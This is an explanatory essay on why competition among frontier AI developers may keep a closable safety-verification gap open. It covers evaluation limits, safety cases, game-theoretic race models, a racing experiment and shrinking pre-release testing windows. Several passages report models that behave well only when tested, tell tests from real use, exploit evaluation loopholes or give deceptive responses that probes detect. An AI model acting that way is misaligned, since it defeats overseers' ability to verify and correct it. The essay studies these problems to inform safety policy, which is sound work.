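# How competition can keep a closable gap in AI safety verification open

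## What a closable verification gap is

Verifying that an AI system is safe means producing evidence strong enough to justify that claim for a stated use. This takes time, and for the most capable general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, the evidence lags behind the models' abilities. The verification gap is the difference between what a system can do and what its evaluators can justifiably claim about its safety. The gap is closable if a finite amount of further work would close it. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, compete for customers and investment, and their governments compete too. This competition could keep a closable gap open by leading someone to deploy a system before its evaluators finish.

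### Measuring a danger and ruling one out

Much of the testing of AI models measures ability. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a dangerous-capability evaluation scores a model on proxy tasks that should provide strong evidence of how close the model is to a threshold of severe harm. Evaluators can't let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they can use a proxy, such as whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. A high score shows ability but not how the model would use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) follows Shevlane and colleagues in separating ability from propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully. Completing a task in an evaluation is little evidence of when a system would attempt that task unprompted, or how reliably it would succeed.

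Low scores are harder to interpret. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts the work of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which observed that models that fail a test on their own often pass when given tools and better supporting software. For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating capability results as lower bounds. Tests also miss faults that better tools would not reveal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

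A worse case is a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such a model leaves the same behavioural record as one that never had the dangerous trait. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how often the test catches models that have the trait. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a model has a 10% chance of having the trait before testing, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result from a test that catches half of the models with the trait lowers that chance to about 5%, and one from a test that catches 95% of them lowers it to about 0.6%. If every model with the trait conceals it and passes, the chance stays at 10%, however many times the evaluators run the test.

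Evaluators often do not know which of these tests they have. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to identify a risk does not mean the risk is low, since red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses) often miss faults when they lack access or resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that poor tests create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden danger exists.

So it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. If regulators must show that a model is dangerous, a test that finds no danger is enough to clear it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal by Miotti and Wasil that would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", which Miotti and Wasil describe as common practice in high-risk sectors. That evidence generally takes longer to produce than a test that finds no danger, and this difference causes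 most of the problems with timing.

### What safety engineers mean by the same words

In high-risk industries, a developer's affirmative argument for safety is called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers begin the case when development begins and maintain it until they decommission the system. On this view, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument.

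AI researchers took up the term in earnest around 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins and colleagues object that in practice the AI versions mostly argue, late in development, that the developer examined a finished model and found nothing wrong, which is still an empty search. The objection has lost some of its force since September 2026, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

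"Verification" also has a narrower meaning in engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and Myers West, separates it from validation: verification ensures that a system meets its safety specifications as designed, while validation confirms that it serves its purpose in its real environment without unacceptable risk. Both need a specified use and a threshold set in advance, which engineers often express as a safety integrity level. At the lowest of the four levels, a protective function may fail 1 to 10% of the times it is needed; at the highest, 0.001 to 0.01%. General-purpose AI has nothing comparable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Governments have not agreed what level of risk would be acceptable if such assurances were possible.

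People in AI use "verification" for both of the engineers' tasks, and sometimes for others. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use it for people checking the output of AI agents at work. Diplomats use it for checking that a party keeps an agreement, which is compliance verification and is separate from whether any AI system is safe.

### Needed time and available time

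Needed time, N, is how long verification work would take to support a safety claim about a system of a given capability. Available time, A, runs from when that work can usefully begin to when some developer deploys such a system. The gap closes only if A is at least as long as N.

N depends heavily on the claim. Seth and Sankarapu judge that behavioural testing is enough to show that a capability is present or to put bounds on bias, but not to show that a model has no hidden objective. For the same model and release date, evaluators may have ample time to verify the first kind of claim and far too little to verify the second.

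An in-principle limit is one that no amount of time or effort would remove, and it makes N infinite. The usual candidate comes from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives the intuition. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker of whether a model is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. An adversary could then write a model that runs the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves if the verdict is "misaligned", so the checker would be wrong either way. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists "unverifiability" as a corollary of the same theorem. *The Unverifiability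 of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds Gödel's incompleteness theorem to rule out the alternative of proving a system safe before it runs.

But Rice's theorem only rules out a checker for arbitrary programs, and developers need to verify particular programs that they built themselves. Melo and colleagues make this point too. Designers can start from components with proofs of good behaviour and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. Or they can take a model that always finishes its computation, filter its outputs, and replace any that the filter rejects with a harmless default. However, writing a filter that judges outputs correctly may be no easier than verifying the model.

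A model with inputs of fixed size can in principle be checked by brute force, since an input of L bits has only 2<sup>L</sup> possible values. But 300 bits, less than forty characters of ordinary text, already gives about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> cases, too many to check in practice. Such a gap is closable in a useful sense only if somebody finds a faster method. Safety engineers argue that a system's risk is acceptable rather than claim proof over every input, so undecidability does not by itself defeat a safety case.

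A contingent limit exists because of circumstances, such as too little time, money or access. When time is short, N is finite but larger than A. Lack of access can matter as much. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Outside evaluators working under current regulations cannot run such probes because they lack access to the model's internals, and more time would not help without that access. Policy bodies tend to assume that the whole gap is contingent. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus that it must close promptly.

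Available time comes from three places. Verification researchers may have a head start, H, which is the useful work they can do before any developer has the system ready. The first developer to have it can then hold it back for as long as its lead, L, over the next developer. Any time beyond that exists only if rivals agree to a delay, D. In symbols:

A = H + L + D, so the gap closes only if D ≥ N − H − L.

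In an example with invented numbers, N is 18 months, the head start is 3 and the lead is 4. Without an agreement, A is 7 months, so 11 months of work remain when the leader either deploys or loses its place. To finish the work, rivals must agree to 11 months of delay, or 14 if the leader spends only one month of its lead on checks. Every developer able to build such a system has to join, because the available time ends as soon as any developer outside the agreement has its own system ready.

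The answer also depends on what counts as deployment. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay by METR, another outside evaluator, argues that the danger can begin before release, when a company uses a model internally or someone steals it. If risky internal use starts two months before release, those two months no longer count toward A, and the required delay rises from 11 months to 13.

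Real cases are more complicated than this subtraction, partly because N can change. OpenAI attributes the difficulty of rigorous safety cases to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If rivals postpone deployment but keep training, the system they have at the end of the delay is more capable than the one the evaluators set out to study. If each month of delay adds half a month to N, the 11 months in the illustration become 22. If each month of delay adds a full month, no delay is long enough, although N is finite at every moment.

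Some verification work also cannot start until the models to be studied exist. Developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, so evaluators cannot prepare for all of them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August 2026 while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence about model behaviour and safeguards. Smaller runs can evidently substitute for a large one to some extent, but OpenAI was still learning from models it had trained. Such work has almost no head start, and a delay that halts training as well as deployment may also halt part of the verification.

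### What competition is supposed to do, and two other explanations

The thesis is that competition shrinks A even when N is finite. It bears on the lead and on the agreed delay. A developer that postpones a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and countries face a similar trade-off when they think that others are not taking comparable precautions. Catalini and colleagues come to much the same place through an economic model, in which the pressure to deploy persists when checking is expensive and firms turn to deploying unverified systems. (Whether a developer would skip checks that it does have time for is a question for the game theory of races.)

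Competition may also lower the standard of proof. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an AI arms race with China serves to justify lower safety thresholds than the nuclear industry accepted during the Cold War. A lower threshold shortens N on paper, which makes the gap look closed even though the original claim still lacks support.

OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that its requirements slow its releases. A company's account of its own restraint is weak evidence, but it does suggest that a developer can resist competitive pressure enough to give up some of its lead.

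A rival explanation is that the gap has technical causes, in which case extra time helps little until somebody invents better methods. There is plenty to support this. Researchers often cannot trace how a model gets from an input to an output, and Seth and Sankarapu consider the study of models' internal workings too immature to close the gap on its own. Yet they also describe an "incentive gradient", in which the rush to deploy, national competitiveness and the convenience of cheap tests all favour surface checks over deeper ones, though they do not claim to have proved this mechanism. Both explanations can be true of the same model, and separating them requires finding out whether the evaluators lacked time or methods.

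Competition may also lead firms to pay for verification, which would shorten N. Catalini and colleagues argue that as machine output becomes cheap, trust becomes scarce, and the ability to check and certify what AI agents do becomes a company's most defensible advantage. Firms then have a commercial reason to invest in it. But buyers pay mainly to protect themselves, and the same economists identify a market failure in which firms keep the gains from unverified agents and leave society with the risk. Commercial demand should therefore do most to reduce the unreliability that customers notice and least to prevent rare catastrophes that harm third parties, for which N is probably longest.

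## Why a developer skips checks it could make: race models and an experiment

A developer that is ahead has some time to check its system, but checking puts its lead at risk. In an illustration with made-up numbers, releasing a new system first is worth V = 100 to a developer, and releasing second is worth W = 20. Further checks reduce the probability that the system fails from p = 0.10 to q = 0.02. A failure leaves everyone with nothing. While the leader is checking, a less careful rival overtakes it with probability r.

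Releasing now is worth (1 − p)V = 90 on average. Waiting is worth

(1 − r)(1 − q)V + r(1 − p)W = 98 − 80r.

So the leader waits only if r is at most 0.10. The checks would remove four fifths of the danger, but they raise the leader's expected payoff by only 8, while losing first place would lower it by 80. A leader that sees an 11% chance of losing its place skips the checks, even if it fully understands the danger. Having more rivals makes this more likely. Four rivals that each have an independent 3% chance of overtaking the leader are enough to push r above 0.11.

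An agreement to wait would raise the leader's expected payoff from 90 to 98 and the follower's from 18 to 19.6. But a follower that broke the agreement and won by releasing without checks would expect 90. The leader can foresee this, so if it thinks the follower has more than a one-in-ten chance of cheating successfully, it releases at once and the agreement collapses.

### How rivals, enmity and information change the risk

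In that example the amount of checking is fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which competitors choose how careful to be. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

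A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly counts and the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

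The three authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. The simplest case is one where no team knows even its own capability, which they thought was close to the real state of AI research at the time. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

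s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en.

Once teams are below full safety, doubling either their number or their enmity halves their precautions.

Knowledge changes the choice. A team that knows its own capability, but not the others', sets s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams cut corners to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its margin over the second team. At full enmity its precautions are exactly as large as its lead. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

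| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every row, and total ignorance is the safest state. But more information doesn't always raise the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everyone knows everything. Extra teams can also lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

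Later work supports the result on the number of teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The result on information is harder to generalize. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so knowledge of a rival can only change how much safety a team gives up. Firms that interact repeatedly might use the same knowledge to maintain an agreement.

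### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in one kind of race, developers would not slow down no matter how terrible failure would be. Two rivals compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time τ spent on safety research: π = 1 − e<sup>−λτ</sup>. Developers can therefore reach any level of confidence short of certainty in a finite time, about 3/λ for 95%, so the gap is closable in this model.

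If the system is unsafe, both rivals lose D. If it is safe, the second mover gets a share S of its value, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A rival wants to deploy first as soon as the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so that decision does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the side that holds back survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

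As an illustration with invented numbers, let S = 0, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100. Each rival wants to be first once V passes I/π = 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only when V passes (I + (1 − π)D)/π = 37.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the suicide region, where a rational competitor deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. If D doubles to 200, the region stretches from 12.5 to 62.5. A planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait still longer, until V reached 62.5 with D at 100, or 112.5 with D at 200.

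Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. It could even speed the race up. A developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to go first, worth D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. The developers most worried about catastrophe may therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. If a developer puts the probability that its system is safe at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, then with D = 100 this additional reason is worth 10, which cancels the whole cost of deployment.

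The cancellation depends on what happens when a developer holds back. Tan compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy now, at the same level of safety. In the release decision at the start, that is the case r = 1. Suppose that every failure there also costs each developer a loss D. Waiting then beats immediate release by

8 − 80r + 0.08(1 − r)D.

The term in D vanishes at r = 1, as Tan finds, but remains at any lower r. With D = 1,000, the leader waits if r is at most 0.55, compared with 0.10 when D is zero. So the prospect of a shared catastrophe does deter a developer that has a fair chance of finishing its checks. Tan's result is strongest when two rivals are level and each is sure that the other will deploy if it does not.

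Tan's discussion of monitoring fits this reading. Early in the race, if reliable observation shows that a rival is far from having a system to deploy, the leader can stop worrying about losing its place and judge deployment by its expected value, which makes the race steadier. Near the end, monitoring can have the opposite effect. A lagging developer that sees its rival about to deploy may launch its own unsafe system first, because it expects to lose everything otherwise. Tan argues for this late sprint in words and does not derive it from the equations, but it follows the same logic because r jumps towards 1 when the end is close.

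In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh present a less pessimistic model, in which two firms choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing flat out). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on aligning AI, rises at a fixed speed below one. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Unlike in Tan's model, a higher risk of disaster favours slowing down. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour it. A plausible reason for the difference from Tan is that a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival does not follow, which makes slowing down less risky. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse for teams that choose only once.

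Even so, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives some of the best theoretical support for the thesis that competition can keep a closable gap open. When risk rises in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety's speed comes to the firms' top speed. For example, if safety advances at 0.99 and the firms can advance at 1, the firms may still not make the one per cent slowdown that would let safety keep pace.

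### Sharing the prize and paying for failure

These models suggest two ways to get developers to wait: making second place better, or making an unsafe release worse for the developer responsible. Tan examines both.

The first is prize-sharing. If the second mover receives a share S of the value, going first becomes attractive only when V passes I/((1 − 2S)π). The suicide region closes when S reaches

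(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 0.4 in the numerical example above. At an equal split nobody gains by being first. The larger the possible catastrophe, the larger the share has to be. As a way of doing this, Tan points to the "windfall clause" that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, which would redistribute the profits of advanced AI after the event, and suggests pairing it with monitoring to prevent the late sprint.

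In the opening example, sharing means dividing the total prize of 120 differently. The follower keeps to a joint wait only if 98% of the second prize is at least 90% of the first, so the second prize has to be about 57 and the first about 63. A leader that expected 90 from releasing at once would expect about 61 under this split, so it would refuse. Before anyone knows who will lead, each developer expects 58.8 with sharing and a joint wait, compared with 54 if the leader rushes. Prize-sharing is therefore much easier to agree on early, when developers don't yet know who will win.

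The remedy also depends on the winner paying after it has won. Tan assumes that the first developer of AGI will dominate its rival in every domain. A winner that strong could refuse to pay, and a follower that foresees this has no reason to wait. The remedy therefore works best in less extreme races than the one Tan describes, where the winner remains subject to courts or treaties.

The second remedy is liability. A penalty that falls only on the developer that deploys appears in one payoff and not in the other, so it doesn't cancel. Tan proposes that developers post collateral, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. The liability has to be twice D for the developer's decision to match the planner's. Nobody can post twice the cost of global ruin, as Tan admits, but a smaller sum still raises the threshold. For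 disasters that society would survive, developers may be able to post the full amount.

Smaller sums can matter a good deal. Suppose a failure in the opening example costs outsiders 1,000. If the developer pays none of this, it waits only when r is at most 0.10. If it pays a tenth, it waits when r is at most about 0.21, and if it pays half, when r is at most about 0.69.

Catalini and colleagues explain what happens to the money for checks when liability is low. A company that deploys AI agents chooses a verification budget B so as to minimise

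C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s)L.

C(B) is the cost of checking, L is the amount of work the agents do, and s is the share of that work the checks cover, which grows with B. τ is how well the agents follow human intent (not research time, as in Tan's model), and ℓ is the price the company pays for unverified failures. The company adds to its budget until one more pound of checking saves only one pound of expected liability. As ℓ approaches zero, so does this saving, and the budget falls to the lowest feasible level. Expert checkers therefore find work in medicine, finance and defence, where failure is expensive for the company, and much less where harms are spread thinly or take years to appear.

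Checking also produces tools, precedents and knowledge about safety that other firms can use. Each firm pays for all of its own checking but gets only part of the benefit, so it prefers to let others go first. The problem gets worse if buyers can't tell verified work from unverified work, because the unverified work is cheaper and drives out the verified work.

Even a monopolist with no liability would underspend on verification, so a skipped check is not by itself evidence of a race. Competition adds pressure because a firm that voluntarily pays for checks has higher costs than one that does not. Liability may also be of little use between states, whose contest Catalini and colleagues treat as a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always leaves it worse off. They present these extensions as economic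 intuition, leave the full formal treatment for later, and do not test them against company budgets.

### A race played for two pounds

People in such a race may not behave as a perfectly rational player would. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online research platform, between June 2024 and July 2025. After some failed a comprehension test or ran out of time, 338 remained in the main analysis, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other participant.

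In each round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and if they tied, each got 50.

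A winning or tied player who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30% chance. Players could see each other's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The 100-point prize was worth £2, on top of a fixed £2 for taking part, and the total bonus could not exceed £5.

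The payoffs favor caution at the higher risk levels, as long as the other player is cautious too. The table shows average earnings in points, calculated from the paper's formulas, alongside participants' choices from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Each of two always-Safe players | Each of two always-Unsafe players | Always-Unsafe player against always-Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
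|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

Two players in the 90% group who always chose Safe would have earned more than eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, yet participants chose Unsafe more often than not. Part of the attraction is that a single Unsafe move is enough to beat an opponent who always plays Safe. The player who makes it wins by half a step and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group.

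Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results did not support them. Participants played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The researchers had also measured participants' attitude to risk beforehand by having them choose among six gambles, but it did not predict how they played. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe significantly more often than the other two groups.

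The findings about racing come from exploratory analyses that followed. The clearest is apparent imitation. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others, the figure drops to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect pairs that were reckless throughout.

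The effect of lagging, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a participant trailed multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.34, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice (a factor of 1.27, p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead somewhat more likely to choose it again. The data are compatible with a fear of falling behind, but they don't establish that it drives unsafe play.

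To interpret these patterns, the researchers built an evolutionary model, which simulates a population of players who tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. Some players always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and two kinds copy their opponent's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players strongly favor copying successful strategies, "always Unsafe" dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, the copiers who open with Unsafe dominate at 60%, and the copiers who open with Safe dominate at 90%. "Always Safe" never becomes a stable choice, because of the half-step trick.

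But this version predicts almost no Unsafe play at 90%, while real participants chose it 56% of the time. The researchers came closer to the data by making copying depend much less on success and making random switching more common. They had also picked the strategies after seeing how people played. The model therefore shows only that simple copying could have produced the observed pattern.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI companies. The small stakes could mislead in either direction. Someone may gamble £2 for fun but be careful with a billion, while a company that could lose its whole market has far more reason to fear coming second than a participant with so little at stake. Companies also have lawyers, regulators, reputations and staff who may object, and they rarely know their rivals' position as exactly as the participants did.

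A more important difference is who bears the risk. In the experiment, only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid all danger by losing. At the 90% level, a copier who opens with Safe does well against an Unsafe opponent by staying half a step behind. A company cannot escape a catastrophic AI failure by coming second. If Tan is right that shared harm deters less than private harm, real developers may be more reckless than the participants, but the experiment did not test this.

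The experiment did not vary competition either. Every participant had a rival and the same incentive to beat them, so with no group playing alone for comparison, the results cannot show that competition caused the Unsafe choices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that such work applies to real development only as far as its assumptions hold there, and adds that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. The experiment does make it plausible that people with a visible rival will often take a risk that leaves both poorer. Estimating the size of any such effect in companies requires studying the conditions they write into their safety policies and what they do when a rival releases first.

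## Testing before release, from GPT-4 to 2026

If competition makes developers skip checks, testing time should have shrunk as the industry became more crowded. People who tested models for OpenAI say it did. But many tests also became too easy for the models during those years, and extra testing time doesn't help much with that.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported complaints from eight people who had tested OpenAI's models, as employees or outside testers. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), they had "just days" for evaluations that they said would normally take several months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and they discovered some worrying capabilities only after two. They had less than a week for o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. One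 of o3's testers said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

The sources blamed competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names Meta, Google and xAI as the companies OpenAI wanted to keep up with, and TechBriefly adds the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. Testers know their deadline but not necessarily the reasons for it, so their account is better evidence of how much time they had than of OpenAI's motive.

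Two of the complaints were about problems that more testing time would not have fixed. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning models (training them further on specialised data) to see how much a determined attacker could get out of them. According to The Decoder, the newspaper found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Some testers had also worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions that OpenAI was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

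OpenAI explained the shorter testing windows by saying that automation had made testing more efficient. To find in seven days what took two months with GPT-4, testers would have to work almost nine times as fast. That is plausible for some tasks, since a program can try thousands of prompts overnight. But the standard evaluation used by METR, the outside evaluator, shows the limits of automation. It consists of about 1,000 automated runs, which in theory take a day. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review the runs that look like cheating. A tester with less than a week might not finish even this largely automated test.

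The six months with GPT-4 are also an imperfect benchmark. Several security testers on GPT-4's red team told the Financial Times (2023) that the model's answers became considerably safer while they were testing it, so OpenAI spent part of the six months fixing the model as well as searching for faults. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may also need less new testing. For example, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, to be a low-risk increment after finding that it fitted the existing trend.

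The fall in testing time from months to days does not prove that testing became worse by the same factor. A better measure is what the testers could claim when their time ran out. In early 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the release. When METR tested o1-preview, a predecessor of o3, it found no abilities beyond those of the best public model but "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do. A safety claim needs an upper bound. OpenAI made such a claim about o3 when it announced that the model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cyber or self-improvement capability. OpenAI may have had good internal evidence for this, but outside testers with less than a week were poorly placed to check it.

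Companies sometimes released models without safety documents. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, its equivalent of a model card, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. No American law required either company to do more. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that companies had no legal duty to tell the public what their models could do. When a safety document is late, outsiders cannot tell whether the company tested fully and published slowly or had not finished testing.

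### What outside testers had in 2026

For 2026 models, METR has published more about what access it had than about how long it had to test. Its results page gives the date it posted each result, but not when its access began or whether it tested the model before release. METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions it received, but not how long it had to test them.

| Model | Outside testers' time before release | Other details |
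|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Six months | Testers found some dangers only after two months |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | One week for METR | METR had an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 (April 2025) | Less than a week, according to testers | OpenAI called the tested versions nearly final |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Not stated by METR | Results posted on 20 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | Not stated by METR | Result posted on 10 April 2026 |
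| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not stated by METR | Result posted on 15 April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated by METR | Result for an early version posted on 8 May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 | Not stated by METR | METR listed them as not yet measured |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Not stated by METR | METR had the final checkpoint |

These entries are not enough to tell whether windows kept shrinking after 2025. The unmeasured models are also not evidence that developers refused access, since METR says it skips some releases because of its limited capacity. Disclosing the first and last day of access would take a developer very little effort and would make it possible to compare the windows.

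Access has improved in at least one case. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

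### A test that ran out of hard tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Models are usually several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

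METR's David Rein gives examples of its tasks in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview. An easy task is to pick out which of several files probably contains a password, which takes a person a few seconds. A medium one is to write a short script that processes a table of data. One of the hardest is to repair a neural network after somebody has scrambled its internal representation of words, which takes an expert about eight hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times, so that one very slow person does not distort the result.

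It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>),

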